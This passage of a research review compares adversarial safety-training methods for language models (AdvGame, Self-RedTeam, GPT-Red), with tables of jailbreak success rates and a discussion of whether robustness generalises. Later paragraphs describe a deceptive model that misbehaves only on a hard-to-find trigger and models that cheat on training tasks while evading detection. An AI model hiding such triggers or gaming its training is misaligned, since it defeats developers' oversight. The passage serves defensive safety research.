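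Only the threshold has experimental support, and that comes from navigation. Nobody appears to have compared the three on language models.

### AdvGame

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that the attacker and defender should not have exactly opposite objectives. If the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, it can win by getting the defender to output gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. The attacker's task is then too easy, and the defender learns little about real attacks.

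In their system, AdvGame, the attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request while keeping its meaning. A judge then compares responses in pairs:

| Original request | Defender's goal | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflect it by offering safe, related information | Get the defender to comply |
| Harmless | Comply | Get the defender to deflect |

The attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other, and gibberish helps neither of them. Unlike Self-RedTeam, AdvGame uses separate models for the attacker and defender. It trains both models with DPO.

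The table compares the original models with versions trained with Self-RedTeam and AdvGame. The HarmBench, PAIR and GCG columns show how often attacks succeeded. HarmBench here means a fixed set of attacks, while PAIR and GCG adapt to the model. The last two columns show how many suspicious-looking but harmless prompts the model answered and its score on ordinary requests from Arena-Hard.

| Model and training | HarmBench | PAIR | GCG | Harmless prompts answered | Arena-Hard |
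|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 31.6% | 45.0% | 61.6% | 100% | 55.5% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 37.2% | 23.4% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 7.2% | 25.3% | 94.4% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 25.0% | 42.5% | 42.8% | 98.8% | 33.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 23.7% | 25.3% | 72.8% | 13.6% |
| AdvGame | 7.4% | 9.1% | 24.4% | 69.9% | 41.0% |

AdvGame made both models much safer and improved their ordinary answers. It did no better than Self-RedTeam against GCG attacks, which use garbled text that its training didn't cover. The Llama version also refused or deflected about 30% of the harmless prompts, though it answered slightly more of the prompts in XSTest, another harmless set, than the original model did.

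The new objective probably explains only part of AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam. The version of AdvGame closest to Self-RedTeam learns by GRPO and differs from it mainly in the objective and the use of separate models. Disguised harmful prompts succeeded 22.3% of the time against Qwen trained with that version, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam and 8.5% for the full AdvGame. Other choices also had large effects. The full AdvGame's rate rose to 30.8% when the judge scored responses one at a time, and to 49.5% when the training examples came from the latest models instead of a moving average of recent ones. Keeping the attacker fixed raised it to only 16.6%.

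*Learning to Attack and Defend* also casts doubt on whether opposed goals are the problem. Its attacker and defender have exactly opposite rewards on harmful requests, and the defender gets a separate reward for helping with harmless ones. The attacker gets no reward for gibberish because the score requires an on-topic response. With a 14-billion-parameter attacker, HarmBench attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time, the same rate as for AdvGame, though disguised prompts succeeded 21.2% of the time. A careful definition of failure may therefore close the loophole as effectively as changing the game.

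The comparison between the two systems is rough because they use different judges. For the same untrained Qwen model, Paulus and colleagues report a HarmBench success rate of 31.6%, while the Microsoft team reports 18.8%. On XSTest, they report that the untrained model answered 82.4% and 95.6% of harmless prompts, respectively. The Microsoft system's apparent lead over AdvGame on that test, 95.6% to 81.2%, is therefore mostly due to the different judges.

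### Whether adversarial training ever reaches robustness

Shah and colleagues doubt that adversarial training can "bottom out" in a robust model. It may fix only one easily found kind of attack, after which another kind works.

Work on Go gives good reason for this doubt. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) studied KataGo, a program that plays far better than people but loses to a known trick called the cyclic attack. The researchers trained KataGo on examples of the attack, and separately ran repeated rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to resist them. Both defences left it vulnerable, even to new versions of the cyclic attack.

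Selecting for regret instead of loss would probably not have helped. A program that strong could presumably have won nearly all the games it lost by playing better, so the two objectives would have selected much the same positions. The defences failed because what the program learned didn't carry over to new attacks.

Some evidence suggests that regret can reduce dependence on a single attacker. *Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained agents to limit their regret under hostile disturbances, without using a particular attacker in training. Agents trained against one did badly even under random disturbances, a weaker form of attack. But those results come from small reinforcement-learning agents, and the benefit may come more from avoiding a single attacker than from regret itself. Shah and colleagues discuss minimax regret as a way to make agents less overconfident,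 but expect its purest forms to reduce performance significantly.

Evidence is mixed on whether adversarial training protects language models against unfamiliar attacks. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warned that it can make models less robust to some attacks they haven't trained on. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) notes that many methods target a single kind of attack and that researchers rarely test whether the protection transfers. But *IH-Challenge* (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini against attacks generated during training and found that its robustness extended to unfamiliar attacks and tasks. In a July 2026 article about GPT-Red, OpenAI reports that more training kept uncovering new threats that broke existing models, but also made later models more resistant to them. GPT-5.6 Sol fails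 on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. That is real progress, though there is no sign yet that the discovery of new threats will end.

Changing the objective can stop the search from wasting effort on impossible prompts, and a reward for variety can make it search more widely. One problem that remains under any objective is that the judge may miss a failure. The target then appears to have done well, and both its loss and its regret are too low. AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* raises a similar concern about models that cheat on their training tasks: if developers fix each trick they catch, the tricks that are harder to catch will probably remain.

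The attacker may also be unable to write some of the dangerous prompts. Shah and colleagues describe a deceptive model that misbehaves only when it is shown the factors of an enormous number. A red team may be unable to find these factors, even though anyone could check them. Shah and colleagues suggest searching over the model's internal activity instead of its prompts. The developer could then create the internal state that seeing the factors would produce, and train the model not to misbehave in that state.

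More broadly, they advise checking a model with different techniques from those used to train it. OpenAI partly did this by measuring robustness in held-out environments, but GPT-Red still wrote the attacks. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several turns and limited at attacks hidden in images, so the 0.05% is weak evidence about either. The case for lasting robustness would be stronger if new attackers, trained by other methods and kept out of the defender's training, also found fewer severe failures with each generation of models.
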